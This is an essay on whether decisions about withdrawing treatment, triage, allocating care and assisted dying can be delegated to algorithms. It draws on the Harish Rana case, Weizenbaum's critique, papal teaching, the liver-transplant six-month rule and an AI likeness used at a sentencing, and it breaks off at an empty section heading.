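# Delegating Decisions about Care, Dignity and the End of Life to Algorithms

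## The decisions at issue and what it means to delegate them

Doctors, relatives, judges and officials decide whether a patient stays alive, who receives a scarce treatment, how much help a dependent person gets, and whether someone may have help to die. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies already use algorithms for parts of this work, and philosophers, lawyers and clinicians disagree about how far this may go. Some hold that judgements about compassion or the worth of a life cannot be delegated to a machine at all, while others hold that delegation is safe once somebody has specified the criteria well. They disagree partly because "decision", "delegate" and "cannot" each have several meanings here, which an actual case helps to distinguish.

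### A patient who left no instructions

Harish Rana was a twenty-year-old engineering student in India when he fell from a fourth floor in August 2013. The fall tore nerve fibres throughout his brain and left him in a vegetative state. He slept and woke, opened his eyes and breathed without a ventilator, but showed no awareness of himself or of anyone else. For more than twelve years he received food and water through a tube into his stomach, and his family nursed him at home. In March 2026 the Supreme Court of India permitted doctors to stop the feeding (*Harish Rana vs Union Of India*, 2026). He died in a palliative care department on 24 March, according to The Quint's *Harish Rana Passes Away*.

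The judges had to deal with several questions, of which only the prognosis was medical in the ordinary sense. A board of four specialists visited Rana at home and judged his chance of recovery negligible. A second board, from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, examined him again and concluded that the damage was irreversible and that the feeding kept him alive with no likelihood of repairing his brain. A prognosis is a claim of fact, which later events can confirm or refute.

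Nobody had any record of what Rana himself would have wanted. His family told the lawyers that he had been energetic, went to the gym and loved football. The judges inferred from this, the medical opinion and the family's own considered view that he would have refused the tube. The inference is weak, because people who love football surely disagree about feeding tubes. In *Dignity at the End* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raghav Sengupta welcomes much of the judgment but objects that the court set no clear threshold of evidence for such inferences and did not look hard at how exhaustion, grief or lack of money can shape what a family sees as futile. Rana's ageing parents told the lawyers that they worried about who would look after him when they no longer could. That worry is understandable, but it isn't evidence of what their son wanted.

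The judges also had to decide whether continuing treatment was worthwhile. They started from a strong presumption in favour of preserving life and weighed the benefits of continued treatment against its burdens (pain, invasiveness, indignity) in what English courts call a balance sheet. A prognosis alone cannot settle that balance, as Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, argues in the Harvard Gazette interview *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* If a model gives a patient less than a 5 percent chance of survival, she says, doctors still have to decide what they ought to do. She would look at the same 5 percent differently for the victim of a violent assault and for someone who has battled a chronic illness for years, has had a wonderful life and does not want to go through it again.

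Last, somebody had to answer for the choice. Under the Indian framework, which the court applied in full for the first time in this case, the first medical board may not certify anything until the next of kin have consented in writing. A second board with entirely different members must then agree. No court is needed unless the second board disagrees, in which case relatives, doctors or hospital staff may go to the High Court. The framework spreads responsibility over several named people, each of whom can later explain what they did.

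Handing "the decision" about Rana to an algorithm could therefore mean handing over any of these questions and keeping the rest. Someone who is happy to let a model estimate the odds of recovery may refuse to let it contribute to the balance sheet.

### Four families of decision

Rana's case belongs to the first of four types of decision, withdrawing or withholding treatment. The patient in such cases usually cannot speak for himself, and the decision can arise even when no other patient is waiting for the treatment he gives up.

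Triage and organ allocation differ on that point. There are fewer ventilators, intensive-care beds or livers than people who need them, so giving one to a patient means another goes without. Hospitals commonly rank the candidates by a triage score, which usually represents predicted survival.

Decisions about allocating care and coverage are less dramatic but affect far more people. An official decides how many hours of help a disabled person receives at home, or an insurer decides how many days of nursing it will pay for. These decisions recur, and a later one can correct an earlier one, but it cannot undo the months a person has already spent without help.

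In assisted dying, the person affected can speak and has asked for help to die. Others still have to decide whether the request meets the legal conditions, which typically concern the person's illness or suffering, their ability to make the request, and whether it is voluntary.

### The clinical and legal vocabulary

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical choice. It is specific to each choice, so a patient with early dementia may have the capacity to refuse an injection but not to decide about a complicated operation. A patient who expects to lose capacity can write an advance directive, which records what treatment she would accept. If she loses capacity without one, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her.

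Surrogates follow one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, and the surrogate's own values do not count. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient. Legal systems combine the two to different degrees. The Supreme Court of India made best interests the governing test and substituted judgement a strong element within it, so what Rana would have wanted carried great weight but did not decide the matter alone.

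In practice the two are hard to separate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that there is often no medically superior option, and that what is best depends on how the patient would trade a longer life against a better one. They therefore propose a preference predictor, a model that estimates the patient's choice from data, as one source of information for the people who decide.

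The remaining terms concern the manner of death. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) defines active euthanasia as ending a life by a direct step, such as giving a lethal drug, and passive euthanasia as withholding or withdrawing life support. If the doctor supplies the drug and the patient takes it, this is usually called physician-assisted suicide. Euthanasia is voluntary when the patient asks for it and non-voluntary when the patient cannot express a preference, as Rana could not. Indian law permits only passive euthanasia. According to The Indian Express' *How the Supreme Court allowed passive euthanasia for Harish Rana*, the judges reasoned that a doctor who injects a drug introduces a new cause of death, whereas a doctor who withdraws treatment lets the existing injury take its course.

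Timms and Govind (2026), in *Withdrawal of care at end of life*, call the term "passive euthanasia" obsolete and misleading, arguing that stopping inappropriate treatment is neither passive nor euthanasia. They cite the Indian Council of Medical Research, which advised doctors in 2018 to drop the phrase because euthanasia involves an intention to kill. They also warn that doctors may avoid lawful withdrawals that are called euthanasia, because Indian professional rules treat euthanasia as misconduct, and that frightened patients may come to distrust doctors. The Indian Association of Palliative Care likewise insists, in its *Press Release Harish Rana judgment* (2026), that the judgment did not legalise euthanasia. The court kept the phrase, although one of its judges had written in 2018 that nobody could regard the withdrawal of devices that artificially prolong life as an act to achieve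 a good death. "Withdrawing treatment" is a neutral term for the same practice.

### Algorithms and levels of delegation

Here, an algorithm is any explicit procedure that turns facts about a case into an output, whether it is a paper checklist or a trained model. The Indian two-board framework is not an algorithm in this sense, because it sets out whom to consult and in what order but leaves the answer to the people consulted. The second board did use something close to an algorithm when it compared its findings about Rana with a table of diagnostic criteria for the permanent vegetative state.

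That table shows the lowest level of delegation, at which an algorithm informs people by supplying a fact or an estimate, and they work out what to do. At the second level, it recommends a course of action. At the third, it decides subject to human sign-off, so its output takes effect once a person has approved it. At the fourth and highest level, it decides alone. "Decides" means only that the output takes effect without anyone's further judgement, and doesn't imply that the algorithm has a mind.

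Radiology offers examples of the upper levels. Software reads an image and suggests a diagnosis, which a radiologist confirms or rejects. Most legal experts then hold the radiologist responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The same software can recommend or decide subject to sign-off, depending on how the radiologist works. It recommends if she studies the image herself and consults the suggestion as a second opinion, but it moves up a level if the suggestion is already the draft report and she merely approves it.

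Some systems have reached the highest level of delegation. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared LumineticsCore to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and the European Union has approved ChestLink to write the reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Both examples concern diagnosis, which lies outside the four families of decisions.

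Other authors define the levels slightly differently. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, also sorts medical AI into four levels by how much it decides on its own, and links them to what the doctor must tell the patient and who is liable. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked Americans to place 100 everyday and professional tasks on a scale from no AI to full automation. The average answer was not full automation for any task. This is weak evidence even about attitudes, because each version of the survey had only about five answers per task, all collected before today's language models existed.

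A single ladder also doesn't show the distinctions that *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) draws between how much of a task the AI carries out, how far the human stays involved, and how much the AI directs the activity. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting to collaborate with it was not independently linked to wanting more automation. These distinctions matter in cases like Rana's, because a model could read thirteen years of hospital notes and draft a prognosis, doing much of the work without directing any of it.

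### What "non-transferable" can mean

People who call a judgement non-transferable may be making any of four claims. They may mean that a machine is unable to make it, or that the person affected is owed a human decision-maker. They may also mean that transferring the act turns it into a different act, as might happen with an apology, or that people who delegate the judgement lose something. These claims are independent, so if a model predicted patients' choices without error, that would refute the claim of inability on that one question but would not affect the other three.

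Inability is the easiest of the four to test, at least for prognosis, because researchers can give doctors and a model the same records and compare both sets of predictions with what happened to the patients. Predictions of patients' wishes are harder to check. Earp and colleagues note that the patient may have left no statement and cannot answer now, that she may die because of the decision, and that if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. The best test they can offer is to ask people who still have capacity what they would want in a described situation, and to see how well relatives or a model predict the answers. Because these choices are hypothetical, a good score is only indirect evidence that relatives or the model can predict what actual patients would want.

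Even this much is missing for the balance sheet, because people who disagree about the right answer cannot agree on a score. Some people who deny that a machine has the ability mean that it does not understand a patient's reasons, not that it is inaccurate. Earp and colleagues grant that a language model probably lacks understanding if the word requires conscious grasp, but reply that a tool for supplying information does not need it. That disagreement is about what the job requires, which a performance test cannot settle. A claim of inability that does concern performance becomes outdated quickly, since it holds only for the systems tested so far.

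Even if a machine would have reached the same answer about Rana as the boards and judges did, someone may still hold that he was owed a decision by human beings. Brendel is doubtful about using language models to judge capacity or to work out what a patient would have wanted, and the reason she gives in the Harvard Gazette is respect, not error rates. Surveys can show whether patients feel slighted by a machine's decision, and statutes can show whether they have a legal right to a human one, but neither can settle whether they are morally owed one. Rana could not feel slighted, yet people who believe patients are owed a human decision believe it of him too, and someone who does feel slighted may be mistaken about having been wronged. Experiments can still refute particular arguments. For example, if the case for a human decision-maker rests on the humiliation patients suffer, it fails if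 they turn out to suffer none. But any conclusion from such a finding about what a person is owed also requires a moral premise, which the experiment does not supply.

Consent is the clearest example of the claim that the act itself changes. The Indian framework requires the next of kin to consent in writing. Even if a program predicted with perfect accuracy that Rana's parents would sign, its prediction would not be their consent. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people do dispute whether mercy, forgiveness or a judgement that a life has become a burden to the person living it works in the same way, or is more like a diagnosis, which is the same whoever makes it. Research on how people use these words is relevant to what they mean. But before an experimenter can count how often a machine has shown mercy, she has to decide what would count as showing it, which is the point in dispute.

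Whether people lose something by delegating is again largely a factual question, though it takes a long time to answer. Lubars and Tan give the example of an aspiring writer, who is unlikely to get the same satisfaction from having a machine do the writing, however good the text. Doctors who stop making a kind of judgement might lose the skill, and relatives who defer to a prediction might later feel that they abandoned someone. Relatives might equally feel relief. Earp and colleagues hope so, because deciding for a dying relative is often very stressful and a prediction based on the patient's own words could ease the burden. Researchers can find out which of these happens through interviews and follow-up studies, if they run long enough; a six-month trial will not detect a skill that fades over ten years. How much a doctor's lost skill should count against a patient's better care is a separate,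 moral question.

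## The argument that compassion, mercy and forgiveness need a human judge

### Weizenbaum's argument and McCarthy's review

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the classic case against delegation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA (Stout 1996), a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. It understood none of what they typed, but some users confided in it, and a few psychiatrists hoped to develop such programs into automated therapy, which appalled Weizenbaum.

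He distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation. Once the goal and the criteria are fixed, a programmer can write down a procedure that leads to the answer. Choosing is an act of judgement, in which a person draws on feelings and values and compares things that have no common unit. The second medical board was deciding when it compared its findings about Harish Rana with a diagnostic table, whereas weighing the indignity of the feeding tube against continued life was choosing. Somebody could turn that weighing into a calculation by assigning a number to each side, but assigning the numbers would itself be a choice.

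Weizenbaum did not rest his case on what computers are unable to do. He conceded that a computer could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who judges another person's life must do so on grounds that human beings could accept.
2. A computer's grounds are alien to human concerns, because it has never had a human body, a childhood or people it depended on.
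3. Nobody should therefore give such judgements to a computer, even one that reaches the correct answer.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, read the book as a work about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was much less sympathetic. In his review, *An Unreasonable Book*, he described Weizenbaum's book as moralistic and incoherent, and warned that vehement, vague moralising invites abuse by those in authority. He judged the uses of computers by their results. He wrote that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, although he doubted that computer science was capable of it. Weizenbaum had quoted him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy stood by the question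 provided that "tell" was changed to "eventually tell".

The exchange became bitter. In a written answer that April, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread his main points, first by attributing to him the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. He also called McCarthy's suggestion that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind the book "bizarre and absurd". In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Ben Kuipers (1976) told McCarthy that the review was very well done, and enclosed a list of the book's good points, which he thought Weizenbaum had obscured with harsh and sometimes shrill accusations.

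McCarthy's question about judges is a good objection to anyone who thinks judges have knowledge no machine could acquire. It doesn't refute Weizenbaum, who had granted that a computer might be right. McCarthy makes a more fundamental objection in his remark about psychotherapy, where he denies that the grounds of a judgement matter at all if the results are good.

The claim that a computer's grounds are alien was easier to defend in 1976 than it is now, when language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing. If asked why a dying man should be free to stop treatment, such a model produces reasons that most people would recognise. Those reasons may not be what led to its recommendation, so the claim is weakened but not refuted. But people also invent reasons afterwards, and a jury usually gives none. If a verdict is acceptable only when we can inspect its grounds and approve of them,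 much human judgement fails too. Weizenbaum could answer that we know roughly what moves a juror because we are human too. That is a reason to trust jurors in general, but not to trust jurors who dislike people like the defendant.

Weizenbaum also argued, more modestly, that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. Advances in technology could make this argument obsolete, but they would undermine the claim about alien grounds only if someone built a machine with something like a human life.

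More broadly, he criticised the habit of accepting only arguments about means and efficiency, which a University of St Andrews lecture slide on *Computer Power and Human Reason* lists as the "imperialism of instrumental reason". In one of his examples, given on the slide, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. A doctor who thinks a triage score unjust, but complains only that it is inaccurate, runs a similar risk, because the developers can answer her complaint by making the score more accurate.

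### The encyclical and the phrase it borrows

Fifty years later, Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) gave a religious version of the argument. It is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that founded modern Catholic teaching on labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The relevant passage on delegation is paragraphs 99 to 107.

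Leo argues that machines lack experience and conscience. Most people will accept this about a paper checklist, and probably about today's language models, though some philosophers leave open whether machines can have experiences. A conclusion about delegation also requires the premise that nobody can properly judge another person's care without experience and a conscience. No member of the boards that examined Rana had lived in a vegetative state, but they had the ordinary human experience of pain, dependence and loss. The argument must therefore be that this experience is enough and that nothing else will do. That is plausible for compassion, if compassion means suffering with someone, but not for a prognosis.

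Conscience also matters, because a nurse or an official may refuse to apply a rule that she finds cruel in the case before her. Designers can make a program stop and ask for help in certain kinds of case, but they have to anticipate those kinds or train the program on cases similar enough for it to recognise a new one. An official who never refuses anything doesn't protect people from cruel rules either, so the argument supports only people who are free and willing to object, and an office may well have none.

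Leo next charges that automated selection hides exclusion behind an appearance of neutrality. An applicant who receives a low score may not realise that someone chose to count her address or medical history against her. This is a serious objection to secret criteria. However, explicit criteria are easier to inspect than a committee's unspoken impressions, and a committee can also present prejudice as clinical judgement. The charge most directly supports publishing the criteria and letting people challenge them, whether a committee or an algorithm applies them.

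He also holds that "alignment" is not enough. In AI research the word means making a system behave according to the values or intentions people have set for it. Even complete success would leave open whose values these were and whether they were any good. A system aligned with a harsh rule applies it to everyone. An obedient clerk would do the same, but a hospital that has bought an aligned system may be more inclined to think it has already dealt with the moral questions.

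Leo is quoting his predecessor when he warns against excluding "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". The words come from Francis (2023), *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, given on 27 March 2023 to scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers at their annual meeting in Rome. Francis was discussing algorithms used in social and economic decision-making, which process data, often collected surreptitiously, on a person's makeup and prior behaviour. He said that prejudice can contaminate such data, that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the opportunity to change, and that we cannot let algorithms exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and, "above all, the hope that people are able to change".

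Francis's argument is narrower than the slogan people have made of it. He asked for caution about delegating judgements and ruled out arrangements that leave no room for mercy. He did not ask for a ban or say that a machine is incapable of mercy. A hospital could use an algorithm and still satisfy him if someone had the power to override its output and actually used that power. His argument also applies to a human official who refuses someone help because of her record. It rests on the intrinsic dignity of every person, a premise that a reader can accept without religious belief. This premise is close to what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect owed to all persons whatever their merits.

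### Who may forgive

Philosophers usually treat forgiveness and mercy as separate acts. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy argues that to forgive is to overcome one's resentment of a wrongdoer for moral reasons. Only some people have what philosophers call the standing to forgive. If a driver injures a cyclist, a passer-by can pity the driver or decide not to shout at him, but she cannot forgive him for the cyclist's injuries. The cyclist can, and many philosophers would add that his parents can forgive the driver for what he did to them.

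The best-known test of the idea is an incident Simon Wiesenthal recounts in *The Sunflower*. A dying SS soldier asked Wiesenthal, then a prisoner of the Nazis, to forgive him for his part in murdering Jews. Wiesenthal left the room without answering. Many later commentators thought he could not have forgiven the soldier even if he had wanted to, because the people the soldier had wronged were dead.

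One argument against delegating forgiveness is that only someone who has been wronged can forgive, and nobody has wronged the machine. The machine therefore cannot forgive, however well it imitates the words. I can see no good reply to this argument if "forgive" has its ordinary meaning.

If only the person wronged has standing to forgive, almost every human who might take the machine's place is ruled out too. A patient who has drunk heavily has not wronged the transplant committee, and a sentencing judge is not the victim of the crime. Neither the committee nor the judge could then forgive, so the argument is no reason to prefer them to an algorithm.

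### Whether a rule can be merciful

Mercy requires authority over how someone will be treated and a decision, based on their particular circumstances, to treat them less harshly than a rule allows. Whoever shows mercy need not have been injured. A judge can show it to a stranger, and an official can show it by overlooking a missed deadline because the applicant was burying her husband.

Murphy saw a difficulty in this. If a person's circumstances mean they deserve gentler treatment, then that treatment is just, and calling it "mercy" adds nothing. If they don't deserve it, the merciful judge departs from justice, and it isn't obvious that judges should. Aristotle called the first case equity, the correction of a law where it goes wrong because it is general. Much of what people praise as mercy in hospitals and courts is probably equity in this sense.

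The distinction helps with the question of whether mercy written into a rule is still mercy. Suppose a benefits office adopts an exception for applicants bereaved within the past month. The people who wrote it may well have acted out of mercy, and the new rule is kinder than the old one. But the next widow who qualifies is entitled to the exception, so the clerk who grants it does her no favour and would wrong her by refusing. Applying the rule is therefore not an act of mercy, even though it carries out a merciful intention. This may be better for the widow, since she no longer has to plead.

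Any list of exceptions will miss some cases, perhaps an applicant whose husband is dying. An algorithm limited to the list will refuse that applicant. A trained model need not have such a list and may respond to a combination of facts that nobody foresaw, so the objection that machines only follow rules does not settle whether a machine can be merciful. A model might be merciful if mercy requires only close attention to the particular case. But if mercy requires giving up a claim one was entitled to press, the model has no claim to give up, and at most it carries out a policy of leniency for whoever installed it.

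### The six-month rule for liver transplants

For decades, many transplant centres have refused livers to patients with alcohol-related disease until they have gone six months without drinking. KFF Health News' *6 Months to Live or Die* traces this informal policy to the 1980s and describes a patient named Gorzney, whose doctors said a transplant was his only chance of survival. His daughter was ready for anything that would save him, but the doctors told her he was ineligible because he had not been sober for six months.

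The rule is a simple algorithm with one input and one threshold. AASLD, the American association of liver specialists, says it endorsed the rule in a 1997 joint report for two reasons. The wait gave the liver time to recover from recent drinking, which might make a transplant unnecessary, and it served as a predictor of long-term sobriety. AASLD acknowledges that for many patients the rule came to function as a punishment, though neither reason was punitive. A patient with severe disease may die well before the six months are up.

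Programmes defended the rule with studies in which about 30 percent of patients who had not waited eventually relapsed after the transplant, which means that about 70 percent did not. Surgeons had presumably chosen these patients with some care, so the relapse rate might be higher among all the patients the rule turned away. Even so, the rule is a clear example of what Francis objected to, using someone's past behaviour to deny the possibility of change.

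Researchers have since tested the prediction. Anbarasan and Bakshi (2022) review a retrospective cohort study that compared patients who received a liver before six months of abstinence with patients who had waited. Across the research on early transplants for severe alcohol-related hepatitis, carefully selected patients survive longer than they would without a transplant, and return to drinking about as often as patients who waited six months. Some centres have changed their practice. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Second Chance* (2024) describes surgeons who waive the six-month rule for some patients, and calls the rule a death sentence for too many. The Australian Alcohol Treatment Guidelines' *Liver Transplantation for Decompensated Alcohol-Related Chronic Liver Disease* still describes six months of abstinence as mandatory.

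If the surgeons waive the rule because it predicts relapse badly, they are correcting a mistake, which is equity rather than mercy, though the patient who gets a liver may see it as mercy. A better algorithm could make the same correction. The surgeons would be showing mercy if they expected a patient to relapse but gave him a liver anyway because he was frightened and forty-eight and had children. The shortage of livers is a moral obstacle to this kind of mercy. A creditor who forgives a debt gives up her own money, but a surgeon who makes an exception out of pity gives away a liver that another patient would have received. That other patient is not in the room and cannot appeal to anyone's compassion. There is therefore a respectable case for keeping mercy out of individual allocations in triage, whether people or machines make them.

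Forgiveness fits even worse. Gorzney may have wronged his family by drinking, and they could forgive him, but his doctors had nothing to forgive. A committee has no standing to decide whether a drinker has earned a second chance.

Replacing the rule with human discretion brings its own unfairness. Salon (2019) quotes Brian Lee, who led a study of American transplant practice and was troubled by regional differences because they make a patient's life depend on the attitudes of local providers. Another specialist said that some people do not accept that alcohol use disorder is an illness. Patients whose doctor holds this view may find the six-month rule kinder than the doctor's judgement, since they at least know what the rule requires of them.

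Because the policy was informal, some surgeons could use their discretion to operate early, and their patients provided the evidence that the prediction was poor. Software that enforced the six-month wait at every centre would have prevented those transplants, and the evidence would not exist. A research exemption could also produce such evidence, if the software's developers thought to include one.

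### The likeness of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, who was unarmed, during a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey, using his picture and voice, addressed Horcasitas. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that ten people spoke for Pelkey and that the video came last. The likeness first said it was a recreation. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, it told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and added, "I believe in forgiveness, and a God who forgives."

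Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, The Copper Courier reports, so she, not the software, worked out what he would have wanted to say. The family had asked for the maximum sentence, but another of her brothers told FOX 10 Phoenix (*Arizona road rage victim speaks to killer through artificial intelligence*) that she had set aside her own opinions and feelings to ask what Pelkey would say. She was exercising substituted judgement, and may have done it well.

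Even if the substituted judgement had been accurate, the words would not have been Pelkey's forgiveness. Only he had the standing to forgive his own killing, and he had authorised nobody to do it for him. If he had recorded a message forgiving whoever might one day kill him, playing it would have conveyed his own forgiveness. Wales could forgive Horcasitas for what he had done to her, or tell the court that she believed her brother would have forgiven him. She could have said either without a machine and without misleading anyone about who was speaking.

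Judge Todd Lang responded to the likeness almost as if it were a witness. "I heard the forgiveness," he said, according to WOKV, adding that he felt it was genuine. Hearing it did not lead him to go below the default sentence, and he imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter. *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (Bontke, 2026) reports that this was the presumptive term under Arizona law and that prosecutors had asked for nine years, though WOKV puts their request at nine and a half. It is unclear whether the total was harsher than they wanted, because the defence lawyer told Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that Horcasitas would serve his sentence for a second offence at the same time, while the state had asked for consecutive terms.

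The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in September 2026 but ordered a new sentencing. The judges wrote that the video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that they found the video had erased the distinction between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and what he might actually have said, and had plainly played some role in the sentence. Wales replied that the family's job was to humanise her brother, and that if the video was emotional, that was the point. Prosecutors have appealed to the state's Supreme Court, so the ruling may not stand.

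The case is weak evidence about machine judgement, because a person supplied the words and a human judge passed the sentence. It is better evidence of how readily a listener can mistake a prediction of forgiveness for an act of forgiving. A hospital would invite the same mistake if it let a likeness of a dead or unconscious patient tell his relatives "I forgive you for letting me go", and grieving relatives may be less able than a judge to resist it.

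### The functional reply

Defenders of delegation can accept much of this and still think that it misses what patients need. Their reply, in the spirit of McCarthy's remark about psychotherapy, judges mercy by what it does:

1. The point of treating patients mercifully is to spare them suffering or give them a chance they would otherwise lose.
2. An algorithm can select the treatment that does this.
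3. The inner state of whoever selects the treatment makes no difference to that benefit.
4. An algorithm can therefore do the work of mercy without feeling any.

A committee member can feel compassion for a patient and still cast a vote that leads to his death, while a colleague who votes for him out of boredom saves his life. If a program had recommended stopping Rana's feeding on the same evidence, and he had received the same palliative care afterwards, the program's lack of pity would not have made his death any harder.

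How people behave in practice strengthens this reply. Humans devised the six-month rule and applied it for decades without software. Where they used discretion instead, a patient's chances varied by region. It is fair to compare a machine with the official the patient will actually meet, who may be at the end of a long shift. Defenders of human judgement often compare it instead with an ideal judge who is patient, attentive and free of prejudice.

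Critics may answer that compassion also helps people notice things. A doctor who cares about a patient asks another question and learns that he stopped drinking the day his daughter was born. This is a good point about doctors, but it values compassion for the information it helps them find, and researchers can test whether a model finds as much. A stronger reply is that mercy does more than provide the benefit in the first premise. A person spared by someone who could have done otherwise learns that he matters to somebody, and a frightened patient may want that as well as the treatment. Experiments on how people perceive machine empathy can show whether patients miss it.

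The reply also assumes that someone has already decided what counts as merciful treatment. This is fairly easy to decide for pain relief. In Rana's case it was the question before the court, since a person who thinks that life in any condition is good will not agree that ending the feeding spared him anything. An algorithm can carry out either view, but whoever sets its objective has chosen between them, in Weizenbaum's sense of choosing, for every later patient.

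Even so, a hospital could use an algorithm to make mercy more common. The algorithm could search patient records for people whom the hospital's rules treat unusually harshly, such as a man who will die in the fifth month of a six-month wait, and refer them to a committee with the power to make exceptions. Tired or prejudiced staff might overlook such patients. The committee would still have to decide what to do about each patient and, if the treatment is a liver transplant, what to tell the next person on the list.

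## The argument that a patient is owed a human decision-maker

Tasioulas notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that nobody has a right to mercy, so a committee that withholds it does the patient no wrong. But a patient can demand respect, and anyone who withholds it wrongs her. Some philosophers therefore argue that a doctor who leaves a grave decision to a machine fails to respect the patient and so wrongs her, even if the decision turns out to be good.

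### Susienka's argument

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), supposes an AI system without error or bias that always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She argues that even then, a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment deserves to have that decision made by someone who appreciates what it means for his life. Her conclusion is close to that of Leo XIV's encyclical, but her argument does not rely on theology.

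She relies on a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, such as a surgeon's skill, and people earn more or less of it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. Nobody has to earn it, so a patient who went on drinking after two warnings has the same claim to it as the surgeon. Doctors can deny a conscious patient recognition respect without injuring her, for example by discussing her chances across her bed as though she were not there.

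Susienka's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A doctor has duties to her own patients because she is their doctor, just as a judge has duties to the defendants in her court.
2. When a decision will change a patient's life, recognition respect requires someone with such a duty to take responsibility for it. That person must endorse the decision for this particular patient, aware of what it will mean for him.
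3. An AI system can produce the correct answer, but it cannot take responsibility for applying that answer to him.
4. A doctor who merely reports the system's output has not taken responsibility for it either.
5. A doctor who delegates the decision in this way therefore denies the patient recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka calls the requirement in step 2 "bearing the moral weight". Under this argument, a model may estimate a prognosis or recommend a treatment, provided that the doctor makes the recommendation her own. The argument rules out letting a machine decide alone, and also having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. Susienka doubts that people who could override a system would often do so.

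Step 2 is ambiguous, because "bearing the weight" could refer to a feeling or to a readiness to answer for the decision. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about someone else should not leave us unmoved, but a surgeon who calmly makes the right decision has surely not failed her patient. If readiness to answer is enough, the surgeon meets the requirement, but so might a hospital director who installs a triage model and promises to answer for all its results. A more plausible reading, between these two, requires the doctor to understand what the decision means for this patient and to be ready to answer to him for it. This rules out the hospital director, who has never heard of the patient, but not a doctor who relied on someone or something else to work out the answer.

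Susienka also argues that people who delegate such decisions damage themselves. She draws on John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracies begin to fail when citizens feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has a reason to ask whether the law is right, but nobody has to ask if a machine imposes the sentence. Surgeons' responses to the six-month rule for liver transplants give this argument only mixed support. Some who had to turn dying patients away began to make exceptions, while others kept to the rule.

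### Whether moral judgement needs a life history

Step 3 needs a defence, because AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, which makes them rudimentary agents. Susienka grants this but denies that they can take moral responsibility. She cites Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argued against autonomous weapons in 2015 on the ground that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. They think moral judgement requires moral imagination, the ability to see certain facts as morally relevant, the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, or moral experiences with a particular felt character. They hold that robots cannot have any of these, even in principle.

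Language models make this harder to believe, since they can revise a principle when given a counterexample, at least in what they write. Such progress is less likely to undermine the claim about felt experience. However, that claim supports step 3 only if taking responsibility for a decision requires felt experience, which would have to be argued separately.

Robert Sparrow offered a different reason in 2021, which is that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of whoever makes it. If a nurse who has sat with her own dying father tells a son that it is all right to stop treatment, he may rightly give her words more weight than the same words from a student or a program. This argument is persuasive for advice, which people take partly on trust, but less so for official decisions. Harish Rana's parents presumably knew little about the private lives of the judges who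 allowed doctors to stop his feeding, and the ruling depended on the reasons the judges gave.

Susienka also argues that even if a machine could bear the moral weight, we would still have to ask whether to hand that weight to something that lacks the obligations people have to one another. But a hospital can give a doctor obligations to a stranger by putting her on the rota. Why couldn't it do the same with a machine? The most likely answer is that duties bind only those who can be held accountable for failing to meet them.

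### The responsibility gap

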